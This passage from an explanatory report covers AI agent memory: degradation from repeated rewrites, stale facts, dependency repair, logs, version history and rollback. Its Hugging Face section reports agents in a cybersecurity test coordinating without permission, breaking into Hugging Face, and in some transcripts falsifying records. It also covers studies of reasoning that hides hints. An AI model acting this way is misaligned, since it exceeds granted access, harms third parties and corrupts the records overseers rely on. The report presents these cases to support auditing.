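Developers can make the judge more independent. The outcomes feature in Managed Agents, described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), uses a separate grader to check the work against written criteria. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it, but its check can't account for a refusal that arrives after the work is finished. *DAEDALUS* (2026) tests the lessons instead of the work. Its agent practises on tasks it generates, and keeps a lesson only after that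 lesson has turned a failure into repeated success.

A correct lesson can also go out of date, for example if finance changes its rules. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with valid experience succeeded at 97–100% of tasks that depended on it. Their success rate fell to 46% with one out-of-date experience and 26% with ten.

### Getting worse at problems already solved

An agent can damage its own memory by updating it too often, even when it has correct solutions to learn from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a test in which a model is given pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then write a program for it. Each puzzle combined one of six ways to select shapes, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven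 changes, such as recolouring them, so the researchers could tell when a lesson mixed up two kinds of puzzle.

They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then received the puzzles one at a time, each with its correct solution, and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it solved 18. (The paper's abstract states that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the main text, 54% is roughly the share it still solved.)

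The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the fall, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had already solved. The repeated runs are more informative. Over ten runs, the model averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons updated one puzzle at a time. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. After ten rounds, it failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs, although it had solved each at least once without memory.

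For example, after 190 updates, one memory contained a single lesson: find the largest shape, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. On a new puzzle that only required erasing one colour, GPT-5.4 applied this lesson and got none of the ten test grids right, whereas it got all ten right without memory. The lesson described one kind of puzzle well, but it no longer included the condition that limited it to that kind, much as "never book hotels" leaves out the missing invoice.

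Including failed attempts in the updates caused a different problem. The model turned a recurring fragment of its own faulty programs into a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, though none of the puzzles used such a rule. So an agent isn't guaranteed to gain from failures as ReasoningBank did, even when the verdicts are right.

Newer models with full control over their memory files also declined, as these scores on 50 puzzles show:

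| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some fall from the best score is expected, since any series of noisy results tends to end below its highest point. Two of the four models ended with lower scores than they had without memory, which is more worrying. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 8 points overall.

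### Keeping episodes and limiting rewrites

The alternative is to keep the records of past attempts separate. On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 51.6% without memory, 75.3% with ACE and 91.1% when its prompt included a plain list of past attempts, each summarised separately by the software. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with past attempts.

To find out which part of an update does the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do when it updated its lessons. It handled one puzzle at a time, always with the correct solution, and then took a test of new puzzles:

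| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, accuracy was 38.6%. The researchers describe rewriting as the most damaging step, but in these figures hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, while forbidding rewrites raised it by only 6.8. An imperfect lesson apparently distorts the next one even if nobody edits it. Accuracy with the best set of lessons was still lower than with the solved puzzles, so the model must have lost some information when it first wrote each lesson down.

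Hiding earlier lessons isn't practical for long, because the model can't see what it has already written. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them no longer helped, and the store grew to nearly five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window. Deleting lessons without editing the rest worked with both one and eight puzzles per update. Updating less often also helped. Accuracy was 59.0% with free rewriting and 32 puzzles per update.

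This may explain why the robot experiment went so well even though GPT-6 Astra could rewrite its whole file after every scene. Each file covered a single task and went through at most 15 updates before the researchers froze it. The puzzle memories covered six kinds of puzzle and went through hundreds of updates. Memory in the puzzle experiments also tended to help at first and do harm later.

### Do Claude's dreams avoid the problem?

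Anthropic launched dreaming for Managed Agents in May 2026 as a research preview. Unlike ChatGPT's dreaming, it lets the developer control what goes in and what happens to the result. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a job works as follows:

1. The developer chooses one memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a model. Optional instructions can tell the model what to focus on or leave unchanged.
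2. The model reads the store and the session transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found across sessions.
3. It writes the result to a new store, usually within minutes or a few hours. The old store stays as it was.
4. The developer compares the two stores, then attaches the new one to future sessions or discards it.

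For the trip agent, a dream could compare the refused claim with several that finance paid and find that only the paid ones had invoices, a pattern that no single session contains.

The design avoids some of what went wrong in the puzzle experiments. A dream can draw on many episodes at once, and it uses transcripts as well as earlier lessons. A bad result needn't destroy anything, because the old store remains. However, the model is also given the earlier lessons and may merge or replace them, both of which lowered accuracy on the puzzles. If the developer adopts the new store and runs the next dream on it, that dream may rewrite the lessons again. It reads the original transcripts only if the developer selects them again, and an agent with 20 sessions a day reaches the limit of 100 sessions in five days.

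Human review can catch an entry like "never book hotels", but it may not catch every harmful lesson. The lesson about frames was clear and correct for its own kind of puzzle, and only a test on other puzzles revealed the harm. A developer could run the agent on a few past claims with known results, once with the old store, once with the new store and once with no store, and adopt the new one only if it does best. Developers can also let dreaming update memory without review.

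Anthropic's published evidence for dreaming is a result from Harvey, a customer that uses Managed Agents for legal work. Harvey's completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests, so it can't have been much above 17% before. Anthropic doesn't compare dreams with keeping the transcripts, or report what happens after ten dreams in a row. Until someone tests both, it seems safer to keep the transcripts and start each dream from a store that hasn't already been through a dream.

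## What happens when a remembered fact stops being true?

Suppose the agent has paid $800 for the train and the hotel when the employee's manager cuts the trip budget from $1,200 to $900. The agent now has $100 left. But its memory store still contains the old budget, and perhaps a note that $400 remains for meals and taxis. Both entries are stale memories, statements that were true once and no longer are. They can mislead the agent in three ways:

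- The search returns "budget: $1,200" but not the manager's message, so the agent plans to spend another $400.
- The search returns both budgets, and the model uses the old one.
- The model uses the new budget of $900, but it also reads the note about $400 for meals and trusts it.

The agent overspends in each case, but a better search would help only in the first.

### The search returns the old value

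Similarity search doesn't favor the current version of a fact, because "the budget is $1,200" and "the budget is $900" match a question about the budget about equally well. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The software stored every version of each fact, then searched for the current one. On the 468 facts set aside for the final test, it ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions and the current version first for 46.4%.

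Sorting the two closest matches by date raised the second figure to 92.5%. But the outdated versions nearly always stayed among the top five results, and the model answering the question received all five. Without dates in the prompt, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters answered 55.8% of questions correctly after a plain similarity search and only 32.9% after the sorting. GLM-4.6 improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

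### The model has both values and uses the old one

To measure how much old versions of a fact reduce accuracy, Murshed compared two stores that returned the same top result for each question. One store had overwritten the old versions. The other had kept them, so they took up some of the remaining four results. Qwen2.5 answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, the gap vanished for Qwen2.5 and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6.

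A single outdated statement in the prompt can lead a model to give the old answer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. In one version of the test, the prompt contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an outdated version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement. With that change, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74 correct answers to 33, while a Qwen3 model with 14 billion fell only from 74 to 65. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated value.

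The danger is probably smaller for something like a budget than this test suggests. The test's updates were invented, and the old values often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, the statements first correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then later named Thomas Kyd. A model wouldn't have learned one employee's travel budget in training. The conflict between the invented updates and the training might also be why numbering the statements helped so little here, while showing years worked well in StaleBench, where the updates were real.

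Retrieving more text lowered accuracy. On a wider set of 100 questions, the smaller Qwen model answered 45% correctly with 64 tokens of search results and 32% with 512 tokens. The results included the latest statement every time.

### Measuring state drift

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term state drift for cases where the relevant fact is in the prompt but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. They looked for such cases in LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, using a version whose prompts contain all the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models from two families agreed that 16 of these failures were state drift. In most of the others, the model used the wrong format or answered when it should have said that it didn't know.

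In one of the 16 cases, a user had discussed a 20-gallon fish tank at length, and had also mentioned a 5-gallon tank and, once in passing, a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there were, including the child's, the model answered two. No fact had been replaced, which is why the definition covers incomplete state as well as stale state. The figure of 16 is uncertain because people who checked a small sample, chosen to include many disputed cases, found less drift than the judge did.

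In real conversations it's hard to tell why a model gave a wrong answer, so Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a benchmark in which the cause is known. Each of its 234 scenarios starts as a list of events, such as a user setting a rule, changing an amount or withdrawing a decision. A program replays the events to compute both the correct answer and the answer a careless reader would give, such as an old total. A language model then turns the events into a conversation over 18 sessions, or about 38 in the longer scenarios.

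In one scenario, a shopper orders 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks will take 20. The shopper later cuts the weekly amount to 7, then asks how many packs to order for a two-week school trip. The correct answer is 14. An answer of 20 means the system used the old total, while any other number points to a different mistake. Every question has three or four such possible answers, hidden from the tested system, and a judge model matches the system's reply to them. In some scenarios, the old value still holds despite a later remark, so a system can't score well by always choosing whatever the user mentioned last.

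### How StateMem follows a change

Fan and colleagues also built a memory system, StateMem, that records what replaces what. With the trip budget, it would work as follows:

1. A model reads each message and writes state units, which are short statements with an identifier, a source, a priority and links to the units they depend on. The store might contain "budget $1,200", "spent $800" and "left $400", with links from the last to the other two.
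2. When the manager's message arrives, the model marks the old budget as superseded and adds "budget $900". The old unit stays in the store for inspection, but the harness no longer puts it in the prompt.
3. An ordinary program follows the links and flags units that depend on the changed one. "Left $400" now needs rechecking.
4. When the employee asks a question, the program puts the active units into the prompt, along with each flag and the reason for it. The model works out that $900 − $800 leaves $100.

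FlowState's nodes also have links, but there the model has to notice for itself that an earlier judgement needs another look.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of StateMemBench questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for similarity search, the best alternative, and 14.9% for the same model given the full history. Scores are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that usually misled a weaker model. With a small Qwen model, StateMem scored 23.3%, about the same as a graph-based search at 22.4%.

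Most of the improvement came from marking facts as superseded, which raised DeepSeek's score from 17.4% with extracted units alone to 29.8%. Removing the flags for rechecking raised the overall score slightly, to 37.3%, because in the long scenarios the flags cast doubt on values that were still true.

The researchers then tried the same idea without a store. They gave the model the whole transcript, together with whatever an existing memory system had retrieved, and told it to trace how each relevant value had changed before answering. DeepSeek's accuracy with Mem0 rose from 28.3% to 71.7% on a sample of 60 scenarios. The extra text and room to write could have helped by themselves, so the researchers also ran a control test. They gave the model the same transcript and let it write equally long notes, but didn't tell it to trace changes. It scored 56.7%, so the extra text and notes account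 for about 28 points of the gain and the tracing for 15.

Tracing added 15.0 to 31.7 points across six memory and search systems and two models, but it made little difference to DeepSeek on LongMemEval. The tracing instructions address the mistakes that StateMemBench was designed to provoke, so the larger gains may not carry over to ordinary work. Tracing also did much better than StateMem's store on the same scenarios. A store like StateMem's is therefore most useful once the transcript no longer fits in the context window.

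### The fact is corrected but the conclusion isn't

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to conclusions when the facts behind them change. They simulated an assistant that monitors supply chains. It received 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong, and stored its conclusions, such as whether a project was ready to launch. The researchers corrected each wrong fact twenty steps after it arrived.

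They then asked 462 questions for which an outdated conclusion was still in memory. Accuracy was 90.7% with the conclusion left in and 99.6% with it removed. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text didn't cause the errors.

The harm was greater on a public set of questions in which each lookup depends on the answer to the one before. In 38 cases, an update made the old intermediate answer wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 92.1% of these correctly when it had never stored that answer, but only 55.3% when it had. When the update left the intermediate answer valid, storing it made no difference.

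Many conclusions that used the old fact will still be right, so recomputing all of them would do unnecessary work. If the budget drops from $1,200 to $900, a train and hotel that together cost $800 still fit within it, but only $100 is left for meals instead of $400. In the supply-chain test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

Chae and colleagues explain which links a system has to keep by means of a certificate, a set of inputs that settles a conclusion by itself. Suppose a conclusion is a function f of its inputs, S is some subset of them, and x_S are the values of that subset. Then S is a certificate if

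f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every possible value z of the other inputs.

The $207 hotel, for example, needs a manager's approval because it costs more than $200 a night. Once a manager approves it, that approval alone is a certificate for the conclusion that the company will pay. The agent can then ignore a change in price, but it has to check again if the manager withdraws approval. A sum, however, depends on all its inputs. To calculate how much money is left, the agent needs the budget and every purchase, and a change to any of them changes the result.

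The researchers prove that, under three conditions, memory stays consistent with the current facts after any series of corrections. Each conclusion must follow correctly from its stored inputs when the system writes it, its recorded links must include a certificate, and each repair must use the current values of all inputs. The proof also assumes that the rules and the structure of the dependencies don't change.

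In practice, a model can supply good enough links. Chae and colleagues asked one to list the memories that supported each conclusion. Its links led to only about half of the downstream conclusions in the deepest chains, but to 95–100% of the wrong ones. The same number of equally accurate links, chosen at random, led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Repairing only the conclusions reached through the model's links took about 44% fewer recalculations than repairing everything downstream.

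However, in these short tasks, asking the model used about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only roughly 2,000 to 2,500. A program with the rule already built in can record the links in under two milliseconds. The trip's ledger avoids the problem because it recalculates the balance instead of storing "$400 left".

### When old memories are worse than none

In these experiments, somebody states the new fact. But an agent often has to work out from its own failures that something has changed, as when finance stops accepting a type of receipt without announcing it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a task in which the agent chooses a tool for each job and a hidden rule determines which tool works. Each run had 160 jobs in four phases: stable conditions, slight changes, a reversal of the rule, and a return to earlier conditions. A fixed program made the choices instead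 of a language model, so that any difference in results came from the memory.

During the reversal, the agent succeeded on 21.0% of jobs with a memory that kept every record active, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with TEPA, which retires records that stop working. The results were almost the same when the jobs involved real data files and software libraries. The agent also succeeded on 21.0% with a memory that kept only the latest successful choice, because the old choice stayed in place after failures until a different tool succeeded.

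TEPA files each record under a key, here the type of job, and counts how often later results support it (s) or contradict it (f). It estimates the chance that the record still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and retires the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. By this rule alone, a tool that had worked 20 times would have to fail 49 times before TEPA gave up on it. The system therefore also retires a record when its recent success rate falls below 34%, with at least three results to go on. Retired records move to an archive, and TEPA can bring one back if the tool starts working again.

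The counting matters less when the new fact is stated outright. When a language model answered questions about changed facts, it scored 89.0% with either TEPA or simple replacement of the old value, compared with 58.3% when everything was kept. In a test with reversed user preferences, keeping every record active led to only 13.8% success. A version of TEPA that tried out new records before using them avoided this harm, but did no better over the whole run than having no memory.

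### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | On the trip | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of validity | Store "$1,200 until Monday, $900 since" | Correct dates, and a search or model that uses them |
| Replacement by key | File both amounts under "trip budget" and keep only the latest active | Recognising that both amounts belong under that key |
| Rechecking dependants | Flag "$400 left" when the budget changes | Links from each conclusion to its inputs |
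| Filtering at reading time | Compare the stored budget with the finance system before booking | Access to current information |

Dates preserve the history, so the agent can still explain why it chose a $620 hotel before the cut, but they help only if the software uses them. In Murshed's tests, Graphiti, an open-source system that stores memories as a knowledge graph, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. Putting valid facts first raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

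Small models may not use dates well even when given them. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026), telling a model to rely on the most recent dated entry raised correct completions only from 62.9% to 65.4%. Correct completions reached 84.2% when the search returned only current facts.

With replacement by key, the model doesn't have to make that choice. In a simulated store of personal facts, Deng and Sinchaisri found superseded values in 70.3% of prompts without replacement and in none of 1,200 prompts with it, provided the keys were correct. If the software wrongly files the $900 under a new key, both budgets stay active, but someone reading the prompt can see the conflict. If it files the $900 under "hotel limit", it replaces the real hotel limit, and nothing in the prompt shows that a value is missing.

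The four language models that Deng and Sinchaisri tested recognised more than 98% of the keys, but they sometimes made this less visible error of filing a fact in the wrong place. As a result, they produced fewer clean prompts than a simple rule that missed many more keys but never misfiled a fact. On open-ended conversations, where nobody had defined the keys in advance, the software gave the old and new versions of a fact the same key in at most 6.2% of cases. That test had only 32 questions, but it suggests that replacement by key works best for a short list of known values, such as a budget or a delivery address.

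Matching can fail even when only the wording changes. In StaleBench, a store that matched exact names ranked the current fact first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name. When later statements used a short form, such as a surname, the share fell to 16.9%. More flexible name matching, applied to both the stored statements and the question, raised it to 83.1%.

Letting a model edit the store avoids fixed keys but can delete correct memories. Murshed rebuilt a published method, ERASE, which finds the five stored facts closest to a new statement and asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The answering model was right 98.0% of the time when GLM-4.6 made the edits and 86.7% when the smaller Qwen2.5 did. With Qwen2.5, the search found no version, old or new, of 13.3% of the facts. Qwen2.5 had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement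 didn't mention. In the trip example, a message about the budget might lead the model to delete the agent's note about trains.

Murshed's comparison of existing systems covered only 150 facts, but it shows that a product's published design can be out of date. Mem0 version 0.1.118 still decided whether to add, update or delete a memory, as its 2025 paper describes. Version 2.0.11 no longer did this when storing a memory.

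Filtering at reading time leaves stored memories unchanged and checks them just before the agent acts on them. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, had GPT-4o cross a grid of ice and holes with a memory of which squares were safe. After some squares had changed, the agent fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs, even though its prompt also correctly described the current grid. With no memory, it fell in 28.0% of runs. When it first compared its memories with the current grid and dropped those that conflicted, it fell in 31.6%.

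The filter removed most of the harm, but the agent did no better than it would have without a memory, since the current grid already had everything it needed. Filtering also depends on how well the model reads the current situation. When the grid was a picture instead of text, some models could still spot the outdated memories, while others missed nearly all of them. And an agent can't tell that the old $1,200 is outdated if it can't see the finance system or the manager's message.

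## What do logs and readable memory let people check?

Suppose that after the trip the agent reports that the employee spent $935, but the receipts add up to $890. To explain the extra $45, somebody has to check the records that the harness kept while the agent was working. Asking the model won't settle it, because the model keeps nothing between calls.

### Five kinds of record

| Record | What it holds | Question it helps answer |
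|---|---|---|
| Event log | One line per event, with its time and result | What happened, and in what order? |
| Trace | The same steps in nested form, with each call under the step that started it | Which part of the system acted, and at whose request? |
| Transcript | All the text the model received and wrote | What information did the model have when it chose? |
| Snapshot | Every stored value at one moment | What was the state at that time? |
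| Version history of memory | Each edit to a memory, with its author and time | Who changed this note, and what did it contain before? |

A transcript contains nearly everything in the event log but can run to millions of tokens, so it's quicker to start with the log and open the transcript only at the step in question. A snapshot can show that the total is wrong, but not how it went wrong. Many harnesses already store snapshots as checkpoints, which let an agent restart after a crash.

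### Finding where a wrong total entered

This is a log of the trip. The last column isn't part of the log. The person checking adds it by summing the receipts.

| Time | Event | Receipt | Total the agent recorded | Sum of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Booked train | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| 09:10 | Booked hotel | $620 | $800 | $800 |
| 09:31 | Booked taxi | $45 | $845 | $845 |
| 09:40 | Cancelled taxi | −$45 | $845 | $800 |
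| 09:52 | Reserved dinner | $90 | $935 | $890 |

The two totals first differ at the 09:40 cancellation, which is the only step that needs explaining. The dinner line is also $45 too high, but there the agent correctly added $90 to a total that was already wrong.

The log doesn't show why the agent missed the refund, because it would contain the same five lines whether the main agent never received the amount or overlooked it. The trace might show that the main agent gave the cancellation to a sub-agent, which received the refund receipt and replied only "taxi cancelled". The transcript then shows whether the $45 ever reached the main agent's prompt. If it didn't, the hand-off needs a field for the amount. If it did, a ledger that records refunds automatically would be a better remedy.

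In a longer task, snapshots of the running total can speed up the search for an error. If the total stays wrong once an error enters, a person can check the middle snapshot, rule out half of the steps, and repeat. Ten checks are enough for 1,000 steps, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

These checks work only if the harness recorded the necessary details. If it had kept the totals but not the receipts, all five lines would look plausible. If the taxi company later charged a cancellation fee and the harness never received a record of it, only the card statement would show the charge.

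### Provenance and version history

A remembered fact is often harder to check than a total, because there may be no receipt to compare it with. Suppose the company's handbook requires a manager's approval for hotels above $200 a night, but a note in the agent's memory gives the limit as $250. Comparing the two doesn't show which is right. The note's provenance, a record of where it came from, who wrote it and when, can help. If the note came from an email about a different office, it's wrong, but if it came from last week's announcement by the finance department, the handbook is probably out of date.

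When software summarises memories, it can drop the links to their sources. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting state, points out that such a summary can still score well on recall tests. The survey cites an experiment by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

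Anthropic's Managed Agents keep a history of each memory. Every change adds a version, and only redaction can alter that version later, according to Anthropic's reference for developers. For the hotel limit, the history might contain two versions:

| Version | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval needed above $200 a night | A developer, through an API key |
| 2 | Approval needed above $250 a night | The agent, in its session of 14 October |

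Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that developers can see which agent and session a memory came from. If a memory was edited on 14 October, for example, they can open that day's log and look for the text that led to the edit. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the software records the author of each change when it happens and doesn't update that entry later.

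Such a history identifies only the immediate author of a change. For a change made through the API, it records the key, so it can't distinguish between two developers who share one. It attributes version 2 to the agent even if the agent copied the figure from a web page. To trace the figure to its origin, the provenance must also include the page.

### Rolling back a bad memory

If $250 turns out to be wrong, the developer can return to version 1 by fetching it and writing its content back. The service has no restore command, according to the technology site i-SCOOP. Writing the old content back creates version 3 and leaves the mistake in the history. The service keeps versions for 30 days and recent ones for longer, so a developer who discovers an error after two months may have no earlier version to return to.

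Correcting the note doesn't repair what the agent did while the note was wrong. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues count three different operations as rollback, although other researchers treat them separately:

- **Internal-state rollback** restores a stored fact, such as the $200 limit.
- **Workflow rollback** unwinds a task that is partly finished, for example by cancelling a train that the employee no longer needs without the hotel.
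- **External-effect rollback** reverses something that has already happened outside the system, such as a payment.

The last two require knowing which actions relied on the bad note. A version history lists only edits, so the harness has to record which memory versions were in the prompt at each booking. The developer can then list the bookings that the agent made with version 2 and check those between $200 and $250 a night. Without that record, they would have to check every booking since 14 October.

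### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators have used the same kinds of record in a much larger case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its records on site for six days. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

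The investigators had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and original reasoning from one agent's run. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also follow how work spread between agents. One agent acted as a coordinator, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received tasks that led back to it.

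The agents' reasoning in the transcripts mainly suggested that they broke in to learn how the scoring worked. A log of the break-in alone might suggest that they wanted to steal the test answers. The reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

The investigators checked the two sets of records against each other by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity, because most of them lacked a small part of the agent's work.

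The choice of records also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a broader set of 1,196 from agents that had used the board. The investigators learned only on that last visit that a name they had taken for a project phase usually referred to the coordinating agent.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They couldn't explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy of the message board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

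In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but a subtler falsification would have been harder to detect. This is a reason to keep logs where an agent can't change them and to compare them with records that someone else holds, such as a hotel's receipts.

The investigators also couldn't read that much text themselves in six days, so they used about $400,000 in free API credits to run agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they left a lot of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

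### Does written reasoning explain the action?

The account of the agents' motive relies heavily on what they wrote before acting. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led a model to its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common way to test this:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
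2. They ask again with a hint in favour of a different option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) checked whether reasoning models from several families acknowledged hints they had been given. The measured rate of faithful reasoning depended on the judging method. A Sonnet model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a method that combined keyword patterns with a second model gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most on hints that tested for sycophancy, by 43 percentage points. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

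People who read only the final answers would have missed far more:

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned it in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures come from keyword searches, so they are only a rough measure of the gap. A log that includes the answer but not the reasoning could still leave out most of the evidence about why the agent acted.

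*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the hint test as a measure of faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and can mention a hint that didn't influence the model. Any written explanation leaves out some of the computation behind an answer, so an omission doesn't necessarily make the explanation false.

A developer can test more directly whether a note influenced a choice by removing it and resending the saved prompt. If the agent usually books a train with a note about preferring trains and a flight without it, the note influenced the choice, regardless of what the reasoning mentioned. The developer has to run both versions several times because the same prompt can produce different outputs. The model also has to remain available. METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had deactivated it after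 the incident.

Developers often can't read the raw reasoning, since a commercial provider may return only a summary of it or nothing. METR's investigators could read it, and they included more than 100 passages in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed only thirty of these in the public report, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

Users may also see only part of an assistant's memory. ChatGPT shows them a summary of the profile it keeps, so a detail could influence an answer without appearing in the summary.

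### Memory made of numbers

A person with access to a text memory can at least read it. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stores its memory of the current task as learned lists of numbers, with no text version.

Suppose the agent is looking for a laptop and has found that it isn't in the dresser. It might be on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf. LAMB has one list of numbers for the evidence so far and several more for competing hypotheses about what the agent can't see. After each action, it compares how well the hypotheses predicted the result. For hypothesis i, the comparison is

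εᵢ = ℓᵢ − the average of ℓ over all hypotheses

where ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual result. If two hypotheses gave it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their scores are about +0.69 and −0.69. LAMB uses these scores to revise the hypotheses, then passes its memory to the model as 12 tokens that don't correspond to words.

LAMB succeeded on 92.5% of ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 62.5% for the same Qwen model trained to use the full history. On ScienceWorld's simulated experiments, the figures were 83.5% and 40.5%. LAMB used about 4,000 input tokens per household task, while the untrained Qwen model with the full history used about 297,000. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, succeeded on 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks with the full history.

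LAMB's memory consists of numbers, so nobody can open it and read that the dresser is empty. The harness can keep an ordinary log of what the agent did and saw, but that log won't show what the agent retained. A version history of the memory would contain only changes in the numbers. During training, LAMB learns to predict facts about the simulated world from its memory. Developers might use those predictions as a partial readout, but it would cover only the facts they had chosen in advance.

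### Research on storing and governing state

The survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, published in June 2026, suggests that researchers have paid less attention to checking and repairing memory than to building it. They classified 435 works by the operations each one studied, and a single work could count towards several:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving state | 269 |
| Writing state | 200 |
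| Updating state | 127 |
| Auditing how an agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after memory became corrupted, or what resources it took. Many of the researchers' searches were specifically for work on governance, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from looking only at ordinary memory research, though they don't claim the collection is complete. The share of works on forgetting, auditing or rollback grew from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

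AOEP-v0, short for Always-On Evaluation Protocol, is a proposed test that sends a system a series of events and then checks the resulting state. In one example, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same entry again, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner asks for deletion. An ordinary memory test might check only whether the final answer is right, but AOEP-v0 also checks whether the deleted value survives in a summary and whether whoever made a change still had permission.

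Each event includes details such as its source, how far to trust that source, and which earlier entry it replaces. It also has a permission number that rises whenever someone's authority changes. For instance, if a manager withdraws permission to book hotels, the number goes from 1 to 2, and the system should reject a booking that relies on permission 1. Scoring follows fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

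AOEP-v0 gives separate scores for things a system must do, such as recording a deletion, and for things that must not happen, such as exposing the deleted value. With a single combined score, a system could do well by storing nothing. A pilot with nine kinds of fault gave these results:

| System | Required actions completed | Checks for forbidden outcomes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the test's rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
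| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
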